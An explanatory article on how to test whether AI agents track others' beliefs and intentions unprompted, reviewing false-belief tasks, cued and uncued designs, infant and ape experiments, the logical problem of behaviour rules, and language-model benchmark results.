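# Testing whether AI agents represent others' beliefs and intentions without being asked

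## Theory of mind, the false-belief task and the role of the question

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these attributions to predict or guide behaviour. For example, a driver uses it when she brakes because she thinks a pedestrian looking at a phone has not noticed the car. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), which said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. Premack and Woodruff called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because the attributions help predict what others will do.

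Most tests of theory of mind in AI systems are borrowed from developmental psychology. The experimenter tells a short story and then asks what one of the characters believes or will do. The subject can learn from the question that the character's belief matters, and might never have considered it otherwise. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) argued in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* that AI research had therefore measured whether systems reason about minds when asked, and neglected whether they do so unasked.

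### The Sally–Anne task

In a false-belief task, a character misses a change in the world, and the subject must predict what the character will do based on that outdated belief. The belief has to be false because, if the character is right about where something is, the subject can predict the character's behaviour by reporting the facts. The prediction shows whether the subject relied on the belief or the facts only when the two differ.

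Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. In the original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

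In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used two dolls to act out a simpler version of the task, which became standard. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" To pass, a child must answer from Sally's point of view and say "the basket" rather than "the box", where the child knows the marble is. In the study, 23 of the 27 typically developing children passed, as did 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children. Baron-Cohen and colleagues took this as support for the view that autistic children lack a theory of mind. Gurney and colleagues note that researchers increasingly doubt that conclusion, partly because the studies behind it relied on explicit questions.

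A child may answer wrongly for reasons other than lacking a theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters through a narrative, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both the old and the present location, and understand precisely what the question means. The child must also resist saying where the marble really is, and children with better inhibitory control do better on the classic tasks. A four-year-old who starts to pass may have just acquired the concept of a false belief, or may have had it for some time and only now be able to resist giving the marble's real location.

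The exact wording of the question seems to matter little, at least for the youngest children. According to Rubio Fernandez and Geurts (2016), children under four scored below chance whether the experimenter asked where Sally will look or where she thinks the marble is. Asking where she will look *first* helped some age groups and not others. All of these wordings direct the child's attention to Sally, so comparing them cannot show whether the child would have thought about her without being asked. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) call tests of this kind elicited-response tasks, to distinguish them from experiments that record where infants look without asking them anything.

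### True-belief controls and orders of belief

A subject could pass the Sally–Anne task by always naming the marble's first location. To detect this, researchers add a true-belief control, a matched case in which the person's belief is correct. Sally stays in the room, or returns before the move, and watches the marble go into the box. The right answer is then "the box", so a subject that always names the first location gets it wrong.

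Psychologists first used the true-belief control for a different purpose, to check that three-year-olds who fail the false-belief version can follow the story, and they can. *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) describes an unexpected result in older children. Between about four and seven, children who do well on false-belief tasks tend to fail the true-belief control, and they pass both only at eight to ten. One explanation is that these children do not reason about beliefs at all. They may follow a rule of thumb that a person who has seen everything will succeed and anyone else will make a mistake. This rule gives the right answer in the false-belief version but the wrong one in many true-belief stories, because the character leaves the room at some point. The other explanation is that the question misleads them. Sally saw the marble go into the box, so a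 six-year-old may see no reason for an adult to ask where she will look, and decide that the obvious answer cannot be the one the adult wants.

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür tested the two explanations against each other in seven experiments. In the first, they removed the question. Seventy-five children aged four to seven had to find a sticker in one of two identical boxes, with help from an adult who had seen where it went. The experimenter swapped the boxes, either in front of the adult or behind the adult's back, and the adult then indicated a box. The child should search that box if the adult had seen the swap, and the other box if not. Every age group did better than chance in the true-belief condition. The false-belief condition became harder than the spoken version, and only the seven-year-olds beat chance. In another experiment the researchers kept the question but warned the children that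 some questions were meant for much younger children and would be very easy. Under some conditions, children then passed both the true-belief and false-belief versions. Three attempts to make the question sound sincere, by having an ignorant adult or puppet ask it, made no difference. On balance the results favour the second explanation, though they don't establish which feature of the question causes the errors.

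Likewise, an AI system that fails a true-belief control may be applying a crude rule, or it may have taken an oddly trivial question for a trick question, and its answer will look the same in both cases.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, and the order of a belief is the number of levels of belief it contains. "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is first order. Suppose that Sally looks back through the window and sees Anne move the marble, and that Anne does not notice her. Sally now correctly believes that the marble is in the box, but Anne has the false second-order belief that Sally believes it is in the basket. Sally will look in the box while Anne expects her to look in the basket, so the correct answer depends on which of these the experimenter asks about. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* (Perner and Wimmer, 1985) studied second-order beliefs in children aged five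 to ten. Such beliefs are also common in ordinary work. For example, a colleague who believes that you know about a deadline will not think to mention it.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text piece by piece. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. Developers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code, called the harness, which assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results, repeating these steps until the task is complete. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, which is working text that the model generates before it answers or acts.

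A model on its own produces only text, so a questionnaire suits it. An agent sends messages, edits files and makes bookings, so researchers can score a record of its actions without asking it anything.

### Cues, and prompted and spontaneous reasoning

A cue is anything in a test from which the subject can learn that someone's mental state matters. The question about Sally is an obvious cue, but a word like "unaware" in the story or an instruction to outwit an opponent can also be one. For a language model, the plot itself may be enough. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that false-belief stories are widely available online with their answers. Most training data probably includes them, so a story with two characters, two containers and an absence is very recognisable.

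Cues can have effects separate from the facts they point to. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 41 open-weight language models on false-belief passages, measuring the effect of what a character knows separately from the effect of how the passage signals that knowledge (the "knowledge cue" effect). People were more sensitive than the models to what the character knew, but the human knowledge-cue effect was within the range expected from the models. The researchers infer that statistical patterns in language could in principle explain the human response to the cue, but not the human response to the knowledge itself. A heavily cued test therefore gives a subject more opportunity to succeed by responding to the wording.

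Gurney and colleagues base their argument on this role of cues. In their terms, prompted theory of mind is reasoning about someone's mental states in response to an outside stimulus. The stimulus can be deliberate, as when a parent asks a misbehaving child how the other child feels, or accidental, as when the child overhears two adults discussing the harm. Spontaneous theory of mind occurs without an explicit prompt and relies on unintentional, perhaps uncontrollable, processes. They compare the effect of prompts to that of memory cues. The right cue helps people recall a word they seemed to have forgotten, but a suggestive one can make them remember things that never happened. Similarly, a question about Sally might bring out an ability that would otherwise go unused, and might also affect the answer.

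Gurney and colleagues give the example of a queue in a shop. A customer notices that the person in front is buying expensive items and, without being asked, assumes that this person is celebrating a milestone at work. A friend then whispers that the purchase is wasteful. The customer may now explain the purchase quite differently, or may keep the first explanation. They then replace the customer with an AI shopping assistant and the friend with the assistant's developer. Without the developer's prompt, the assistant might say nothing, but with it, the assistant might bring up the budget. Which is better depends on the buyer's actual situation. If the assistant gets it wrong, it either spoils a celebration by mentioning the budget or lets the buyer overdraw their account by saying nothing.

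The definition of spontaneous reasoning is hard to apply directly because it concerns a process inside the subject. Gurney and colleagues themselves say that cognitive science has no well-founded method for uncovering the spontaneous reasoning behind a given thought. Experimenters can, however, control the test materials. An uncued test is therefore one in which tracking another's mental state would help, but the materials contain no cue to do so. Success on such a test is indirect evidence of spontaneous reasoning.

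AI adds a further complication, because the prompt may be built into a system's design or training. Gurney and colleagues give the example of ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict what simple agents will do from observations of them moving around a grid. It is trained only on that type of question, so it doesn't need to be told at test time to predict other agents' behaviour.

The first of their three principles for better research is to consider how a question shapes the answer. Results from a test that prompts for a response reflect the prompt, and results from observation reflect how the observation was set up. They consider both methods valuable. The second principle is to study skills that researchers can define, such as representing a hope or a desire, and to make claims only about the skill studied, not about "theory of mind" in general. They think researchers have focused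 far too much on beliefs.

The third principle is to establish ground truth. The marble's location in the Sally–Anne story is a fact, but the researcher decides what Sally believes. A sophisticated subject might reason that Sally knows Anne's habits and will go straight to the box. The scorer would mark that answer wrong, although it takes more thought about Sally's mind than the expected answer does. Uncued tests also need ground truth, but there the experimenter has to know what the other person really knew.

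Gurney and colleagues also claimed in early 2024 that the latest research "exclusively studies instances of prompted ToM". They described their review as neither exhaustive nor systematic, and elsewhere in the paper they say only that most studies are of this kind and that some approaches hint at spontaneous ToM. The claim no longer describes the field. By late 2026, van Duijn and colleagues could report on a word-guessing game in which researchers score how models play with a partner, and on a two-week trial in which agents with email and persistent memory dealt with twenty researchers. Scoring behaviour does not remove the cues, though. Instructions that tell a player to work out what its partner is thinking are as plain a hint as any given to a child in the Sally-Anne task.

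### Answers and actions, with and without a cue

Tests can be classified by whether the researcher scores an answer or an action and, separately, by whether the materials contain a cue. For example, an AI agent might work as an office assistant with access to a shared calendar and email. Its user, Dana, has a meeting at three o'clock. A colleague moves it to two, and the calendar's log shows that Dana has not opened the notice. This situation can be used for four different tests.

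| | Cued | Uncued |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | A colleague asks the assistant, "When does Dana think the meeting starts?" The correct reply is three o'clock. | Dana asks which train will get her to the office by a quarter to three. A good reply includes the news that the meeting now starts at two. |
| **Action** | The instructions say that Dana may not know about the change and that the assistant should deal with it. It passes if it alerts her in time. | The assistant is putting together Dana's papers for the day, and its instructions say nothing about what she knows. It passes if it alerts her in time. |

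The Sally–Anne task belongs in the top left cell because the child's own response is a report, even though the experimenter asks what Sally will *do*. Answers and actions are harder to tell apart with a language model because both are text. The distinction depends on whether the scorer treats the text as a statement to mark right or wrong, or as a step that changes something, such as sending a message or making a booking.

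Cued and uncued are better thought of as the ends of a scale. All four tests must contain some evidence of what Dana knows, or the agent would have nothing to track. The unopened notice is such evidence, and it becomes a cue when someone points to it, for instance with a line in the instructions about keeping colleagues informed. The log is also imperfect as ground truth, because Dana may have heard about the change in conversation, and a careful experimenter would have to prevent that.

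The bottom right cell comes closest to what people want from such an assistant, and it needs a control as much as the Sally–Anne task does. In the matched case, Dana has already accepted the new time, so an alert is unnecessary. An assistant that announces every calendar change would pass the first case and fail the second. It is following a behaviour rule, which is a learned link between observable facts and actions that can give the right result without representing any mental state. A finer rule, to alert anyone who has not opened the notice, would pass both cases, so results on this pair could not distinguish an assistant using that rule from one that understands what Dana believes.

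## Uncued tests of infants, adults and apes, and what they can prove

Psychologists faced the problem of behaviour rules long before AI agents existed, because many of their subjects, such as chimpanzees and fifteen-month-old infants, cannot answer a question about where Sally will look. Adults can answer, but the question would itself be a cue. The researcher therefore shows the subject a scene, says nothing about what anyone in it thinks, and records something the subject does unasked, such as how long it looks, where it looks first, how quickly it responds or which piece of food it takes.

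### Violation of expectation

Infants tend to look longer at events that contradict their expectations. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, the researcher shows events that should lead the infant to expect a certain outcome, then shows either that outcome or a different one, and compares the looking times. In some studies of goals, infants watched an actor reach for one of two toys, after which the toys changed places. They looked longer if she then reached for the other toy than if she reached for the same toy in its new position, so they had apparently taken the toy itself to be her goal.

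*Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) applied the method to beliefs. Fifty-six infants, on average 15 months old, watched an actor play with a toy slice of watermelon and hide it in a green box, which stood opposite a yellow one. She reached into the green box twice more. The researchers then changed the scene in one of four ways.

| What happens | What the actor sees | Where the toy ends up | Where she believes it is |
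|---|---|---|---|
| The yellow box slides towards the green box and back | Everything | Green box | Green box |
| The toy moves from the green box to the yellow box | Everything | Yellow box | Yellow box |
| The toy moves from the green box to the yellow box | Nothing | Yellow box | Green box |
| The toy moves to the yellow box, then back to the green box | Only the first move | Green box | Yellow box |

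In the test, the actor reached into one of the boxes and held still. Half of the infants in each condition saw her reach into the green box and half into the yellow. In all four conditions, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not have expected to find the toy. The effect was clear for both true and false beliefs (p < 0.001 for each).

The results from the four conditions rule out several simpler expectations. If infants had expected the actor to reach wherever the toy really was, they would have shown the opposite pattern in the two false-belief conditions. If they had expected her to repeat her old reach into the green box, they would have expected it even when she believed the toy was in the yellow one. They also did not expect her to reach for whatever she had last watched move, because in the top row of the table that was the yellow box.

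One simple expectation, which Onishi and Baillargeon discuss themselves, still fits every row: people look for a thing where they last saw it disappear. An infant who relied on it would still have to separate what the actor saw from what the infant saw, and use the actor's view to predict her behaviour. Onishi and Baillargeon nevertheless prefer to say that infants attribute beliefs, for two reasons. First, they assume that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour through mental states, which a sceptic has no reason to grant. Second, they had evidence, then presented only at conferences, that infants can predict the actor's search when she did not see the toy disappear and had to infer its location from clues. They argue that each new source of information would need another learned expectation, so it is simpler to suppose that infants attribute one belief that many sources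 can update.

Looking time is also limited because it measures a reaction to something that has already happened. An infant may stare because the scene seems odd, without having predicted anything. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, a study of nine-month-olds, looking times after the event suggested that the infants had understood an agent's goal. Their eye movements before the event did not suggest this, and they tended to look towards where the goal object used to be.

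### Anticipatory looking and the failed replications

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording where a subject looks before the other person acts. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra did this with two-year-olds in 2007, and their study became one of the main pieces of evidence for early belief tracking. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. In the first film, a woman stands behind a panel with two windows, each with a closed box below it. She watches a bear puppet put a ball in the left-hand box. The windows light up, a sound plays, and she reaches through the left window to fetch the ball. A second film shows the same events on the right. After these two films, a child who has understood the game should look at the correct window as soon as the windows light up,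 before the woman reaches.

The light and sound signal to the infant that the woman is about to act, but not that her beliefs matter, so the test is uncued in the sense used here.

In the test film, the puppet removes the ball from the scene while the woman is turned away. In one version, she sees the ball go into the left box and then the right box before she turns away, so she should reach to the right. In the other, she sees it go only into the left box and turns away before the puppet moves it to the right, so she should reach to the left. An infant who looks at the ball's last location will be correct in the first version and wrong in the second. The infant is not drawn to the ball's actual position either, because the ball is gone. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 infants and analysed 20, most of whom looked at the correct window.

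The infants had not been given a task, so one who looked at the wrong window may have misjudged the woman's belief or may not have been trying to predict what she would do. Partly for this reason, the researchers analysed only the infants who had looked correctly in the second practice film.

Kampis and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, repeated it with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, using the original films with one changed sound. Among the 90 infants with usable data, only 49 looked correctly in the second practice film, where the woman's belief was true and the ball was where she had seen it. Of those 49, 22 looked at the correct side in the test, which is no better than chance. The practice result is more informative, because if the films do not reliably lead infants to predict an action in the simplest case, they can't show what infants understand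 about false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether infants have a theory of mind, but they conclude that the original study can no longer count as evidence for it.

Other tests of the same kind have the same problem. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues reported a large attempt to replicate four influential anticipatory-looking studies with the original materials. Only one study's result replicated reliably, and it no longer did once they removed confounds from the test.

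These failures led many of the laboratories involved, including researchers on both sides of the debate, to design a new study together, called ManyBabies 2. They began with a test easier than false belief, which Zimmer (2025) describes in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or didn't know where the other character was hiding. Viewers who keep track of the chaser's knowledge should look towards the hiding place when the chaser knows where it is, and look there less, or not at all, when the chaser doesn't.

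*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 703 adults did as predicted but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. Zimmer reports that the toddlers looked towards the actual hiding place in both conditions, and substantially more when the chaser was ignorant, which nobody had predicted. The toddlers had correctly anticipated the chaser in the practice films, so they were following the game. They may be unable to tell knowledge from ignorance, but Zimmer also considers whether timing differences between the two films, or the effort of following them, could explain the result. She finds a problem with the films plausible because other experiments suggest that children of this age notice what people know.

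The adult result matters as much as the toddlers' failure. It is good evidence that adults take account of what someone knows without being asked to, at least when the test contrasts knowledge with ignorance.

### Apes watching films and competing for food

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, adapted Southgate's test for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Forty-one apes drank juice and watched films while an eye tracker followed their gaze. To hold their interest, the films showed a conflict between a man and a person in a King Kong costume. In one film, King Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and the man came to hit the haystack with a stick. In the other, King Kong hid a stolen stone under one of two boxes. The man left through a door, and King Kong or the stone disappeared while he was out. He then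 came back and approached the middle, between the two hiding places. The researchers measured which side the apes looked at first.

The researchers took care that the man's movements did not reveal which of the two hiding places he was heading for. He kept his eyes on a marker halfway between them, and twelve people who saw only his approach could not guess which side he would go to.

Overall, apes looked first more often at the place where the man falsely believed the object was than at the alternative. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the haystack experiment, the difference was only a trend. When the researchers repeated it with the same apes, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other. That difference was not significant by itself (p = 0.28), but it was when the two rounds were combined (p = 0.039).

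An animal loses nothing by looking in the wrong place, but researchers have also tested chimpanzees in situations where a mistake loses them food. Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2000 and 2001. They placed a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room. A dominant animal normally takes any food it can see, so a subordinate does best to go for food that its rival doesn't know about. In the 2000 study, one piece of food lay in the open and another behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant only. Subordinates, released slightly earlier, preferred the hidden piece, but they had no such preference when the barrier was transparent.

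The 2001 study examined whether subordinates respond to what a dominant saw earlier. The experimenters hid food while the dominant was either watching or unable to watch, and in some trials moved it after the dominant had seen it hidden. Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen it being hidden or moved. They were also bolder when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not. The experimenters scored what the subordinate did, and nothing in the set-up prompted it to consider what its rival had seen.

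A subordinate might succeed simply by avoiding any food that a dominant has looked at. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested this "evil eye" hypothesis. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had seen food go into one bucket, only the subject had seen food go into another, and the third was empty. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the bucket both had seen filled, since its rival had probably emptied it. When the subject chose first, either full bucket was a sensible choice. An aversion to food that a rival has looked at would have led the subject to avoid the bucket both had seen filled in both conditions.

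These experiments concern what a competitor has seen or knows. For years researchers found no sign that apes understood false beliefs. Besides the film studies, the main positive result comes from *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017). The study used a test first designed for one-year-olds, which scores how the subject helps someone.

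### When an arrow works as well as a person

Reaction time is one of the most common uncued measures for adults. In the dot-perspective task, which Dana Samson and colleagues introduced in 2010, participants see a picture of a room with a figure in the middle, facing one wall. There are dots on the walls, some of which may be behind the figure, and participants judge how many dots are visible. They are slower and make more mistakes when the figure sees a different number of dots than they do, even on trials that ask only about their own view. They seem to work out what the figure sees whether they want to or not.

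Gurney and colleagues note that the effect disappears when a plain rectangle replaces the figure, which seems to support this reading. But in 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues showed that an arrow, which sees nothing, produces the same effect as a person. An arrow and a figure with a face and a nose both direct attention to one side of the room, so participants may simply count the dots on that side first. Cecilia Heyes, one of Santiesteban's co-authors, calls this kind of general process "submentalizing" because it isn't specific to minds but can produce the same results as mind-reading.

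Gurney and colleagues conclude that the task may not measure theory of mind at all. That is a little too strong, since two different processes can slow people down by the same amount, but the slowing alone is no longer evidence of theory of mind. Replacing the person with something that has no mind, and changing nothing else, is also a useful control for any uncued test.

### The logical problem

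In each of these disputes, a subject behaves as if it knew what someone believes, and a critic finds a behaviour rule that would produce the same result. Philosophers and animal researchers call this the logical problem, and more data of the same kind cannot solve it.

A subject that reads minds infers a mental state, m(O), from observable facts, O, such as who was in the room and which way they were facing. It then uses that mental state to predict an action, p(m(O)). But there is also a single rule, r, that goes directly from the facts to the same action, with r(O) = p(m(O)) for every O. A subject using r behaves exactly like the mind-reader without representing any mental state. Additional experiments can't distinguish the two, because each one only adds another case to r.

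This does not make the two accounts equally likely. A rule must come from evolution or from the subject's experience, and one with hundreds of unrelated clauses would be hard to acquire and unlikely to cover a situation that neither the subject nor its ancestors had met. In response to the infant study, the psychologists Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman wrote that the standard false-belief task supports conclusions about four-year-olds only because these children succeed in a variety of situations that give rise to beliefs. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) cited this demand for variety and therefore tested 18-month-olds with an agent who was mistaken about which object was which, rather than about where an object was.

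### The goggles test

Heyes proposed what became known as the goggles test, a more direct way to make a ready-made rule unavailable. The subject first tries on goggles that look the same from the outside whether they are clear or opaque. It then sees someone else wearing them. Nothing in that person's appearance or behaviour shows whether they can see, and the subject has never watched anyone act in these goggles, so its only relevant information is what it could see when it wore them.

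Senju and colleagues combined this with Southgate's films in 2011. One group of 18-month-olds wore an opaque blindfold, and another wore a trick blindfold that looked the same but let them see. Both groups then watched the same film. The actor saw the puppet hide an object, then the actor put on the blindfold and the puppet took the object away. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the old hiding place, as if they expected the actor to search there.

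Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, adapted the test for apes. An experimenter showed each of 47 apes a white cloth barrier and moved food and other objects behind it. For half of the apes the cloth was opaque, and for the rest it was a mesh that looked identical from a distance but was see-through up close. The next day all the apes watched the same film, in which a man saw King Kong hide an object, then went behind such a barrier while King Kong moved the object and took it away. Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the original hiding place, while those that had seen through it showed no preference, a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.033).

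That result comes from 30 apes, and their first looks did not show it. In the opaque group, seven looked first at the correct box and six at the other. Kano and colleagues argue that total looking time is the more consistent measure, but first looks were the main measure in their own 2016 study. Other goggles experiments have also had mixed results. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person in a see-through mask, but they correctly used what they knew about a screen when stealing a competitor's food from behind it.

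Even if the results hold, the design only partly solves the logical problem. It excludes any rule that the subject could have learned by watching how people behave in opaque goggles or behind opaque cloth, and these are the most plausible rules. But an ape could still predict where a person will search without representing a mental state. It could learn that this cloth blocks the path between an eye and an object, which is a physical fact about cloth, and then expect people to search for an object wherever they last had an unblocked path to it.

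A defender of the test can reply that the ape learned about the cloth from what it could see itself and applied the lesson to what somebody else could see. A rule that includes "had an unblocked path to" and applies equally to oneself and others is close to the idea of seeing. However, I think it is wrong to settle the question by definition, because an unblocked path doesn't establish what the person went on to believe. The goggles test leaves fewer and more abstract rules that could explain the behavior, which is a real gain, but whether apes represent beliefs is still open to argument.

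### Two criteria for a valid test

In 2020, François Quesque and Yves Rossetti reviewed the common tests of theory of mind and found that many do not require participants to represent anyone else's mental state. They proposed two criteria for a valid test. First, it must require participants to distinguish the other person's mental state from their own, so that they cannot succeed by reporting what they themselves see, know or feel. Second, simpler processes, such as shifts of attention or learned associations, must not be able to explain success.

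Unlike a true-belief control alone, a false-belief task meets the requirement of separate mental states. The dot-perspective task also meets it when the figure sees a different number of dots from the participant, but the arrow result shows that attention could explain the effect. No behavioural test can exclude every simpler process, because the logical problem means that some rule will always fit. The demand to exclude simpler processes is more useful if it is limited to those the subject could plausibly have, which differ between an infant, an ape and a language model.

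Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give examples of how language models can pass or fail tests for reasons unrelated to minds. Suppose that Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. In another familiar story, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn, so she should expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she should not. Several earlier models missed this, but they may have failed to work out what transparency implies. People also do worse on the altered story, although not as badly as the models did.

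Another problem is that turning an uncued infant experiment into text may add cues. An infant watching a scene can attend to any part of it, but a reader assumes that the writer included each detail for a reason. Stating that a character cannot smell what is in a bag therefore makes the contents seem important. Hu and colleagues warn that such wording may steer a model or a person towards a particular answer.

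### Three standards of evidence

Researchers who say that a system represents someone's belief can mean different things, each of which needs different evidence. The **behavioural standard** requires the system's behaviour to adapt correctly to what the other person believes. The **causal-model standard** requires its judgements to fit a single model of how mental states cause actions. The **internal-variable standard** requires an internal state that encodes the person's belief and drives what the system does.

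The argument for the behavioural standard is practical. If Dana's assistant reliably alerts her when she needs it and leaves her alone otherwise, in both familiar and unfamiliar circumstances, she has little reason to care how it does so. The standard also applies equally to infants, apes and machines. Researchers generally rely on it when they study functional theory of mind, where an agent must choose actions that suit its partner.

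Hu and colleagues distinguish between a model giving the same output as a person and using the same computation to produce it. A program could answer multiplication problems by looking up each answer in a table. Whenever it got one wrong, its developer could add the correct answer, and its score would rise without the program learning to multiply. They worry that companies may improve language models in this way, by training them on published test items that earlier versions failed. In another example, an engineer hears that children who recognise themselves in a mirror will touch a red dot on their own forehead, and programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself, or whether the test is valid for children.

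They themselves think tests should examine the computation behind the behaviour. Theory of mind can appear in too many kinds of behaviour for any list of tests to cover, just as there are too many pairs of numbers to test multiplication by trying them all. They also think the distinction between behaviour and computation explains part of the disagreement about language models. Both sides can be right, because most of the favourable studies show that a model's answers match people's, while most of the unfavourable ones use altered stories to argue that the model reaches its answers differently.

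The behavioural standard used here differs slightly from matching people, who are often wrong about each other. An assistant that judged Dana's beliefs better than her colleagues do would meet this standard without matching anyone.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue for the causal-model standard in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They say a theory of mind is a theory because the same principles predict what people will do and explain what they have done. It should therefore be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically, and abstract enough to apply to situations that differ on the surface but share a structure. It should also be consistent, so that the mental states a system infers from an action would have led it to predict that action. The model does not have to resemble a human one.

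Consistency can be expressed in numbers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a belief given an action is

P(belief | action) = P(action | belief) × P(belief) / P(action).

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.3 to Dana still believing the meeting is at three o'clock. It also predicts that she would be at her desk at five to two with probability 0.9 if she believes this, and 0.1 if she knows the new time. If she is at her desk then, the probability that she still believes the old time should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If the system gives 0.4 when asked directly, its predictions and explanations don't come from the same model.

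This catches failures that a single score would hide. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, identified characters' mental states in one benchmark 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Muchovej and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also fell short on abstractness and consistency.

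There are two main objections to requiring a causal model. Researchers usually have to ask a long series of questions to test for one, so the evidence comes mostly from cued tests and may not show what the system does unprompted. The requirement may also exclude people. As Hu and colleagues point out, psychologists disagree about whether humans use a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place (simulation) or respond directly to visible features. Someone who predicts other people by simulation could understand them very well without having a theory in the required sense.

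The internal-variable standard directly addresses the logical problem that the rule r and the two-step process p(m(O)) produce the same behaviour. Only the two-step process computes an intermediate value, m(O). Researchers can look for this value far more easily in an artificial network than in an infant, because they can record and change every internal value in the network. They need to find a variable that tracks the other person's belief when that belief differs from the facts, and then show that changing the variable changes the system's behaviour in the way a change of belief would. The second test is needed because a network may contain information that it never uses. Hu and colleagues mention work showing that the internal states of language models encode whether a belief is true or false, but they call it only suggestive.

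A single variable would also make sense of Onishi and Baillargeon's appeal to simplicity. If people can form a belief in four ways, and it can affect five kinds of behaviour, a system that connects each way directly to each behaviour needs 20 links. A system that stores the belief in one variable needs nine, four leading in and five leading out, and anything new it learns about how people form beliefs immediately applies to all five behaviours.

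Researchers who find a variable still have to establish what it represents. A system that follows the rule "people search where they last saw the thing" also needs to store where the person last saw it, and in most experiments that is also where the person believes it to be. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary how the belief arises. If the assistant represents Dana's belief, the same variable should hold "three o'clock" whether she missed an email, misheard a colleague or misread her diary, and changing that variable should change whether the assistant sends the alert.

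## How much of the work the question does

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written false-belief tasks, some like the Sally–Anne story and others about a container with the wrong label. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks so that models could not recall the answers from their training data, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*. An early version of the study credited GPT-3.5 with 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). The final version, published in 2024, covered 11 models and used stricter scoring, which counted a task as solved only if the model also correctly answered the matching true-belief controls and reversed versions of all the stories. GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, scored 75%,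 which Hu and colleagues describe as comparable to six-year-olds.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse than people on faux pas, where a character unknowingly says something hurtful. LLaMA2 did better than people on that test, but the researchers found that this advantage was illusory after they varied how likely the speaker was to know that the remark was hurtful. They suspect that LLaMA2 tended to assume ignorance regardless of the story.

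Many of these tests were decades old and were probably in GPT-4's training data. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote 2,860 new items for *ToMBench*, each a story with a multiple-choice question that has one correct answer. A computer can mark thousands of such items, and most later benchmarks use a similar format. GPT-4 scored 75.3%, while a group of graduate students scored 85.4%. GPT-4 beat the students on the false-belief items, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the many stories with nearly the same plot in models' training data.

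By 2026, the best scores on direct questions about beliefs were close to the maximum. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, whether it was set to reason a little or a lot. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports that models using an added reasoning method scored up to 99.5% on BigToM, a set of Sally–Anne stories in more natural language. The same method reached 97.5% on belief questions from FANToM, in which characters join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it.

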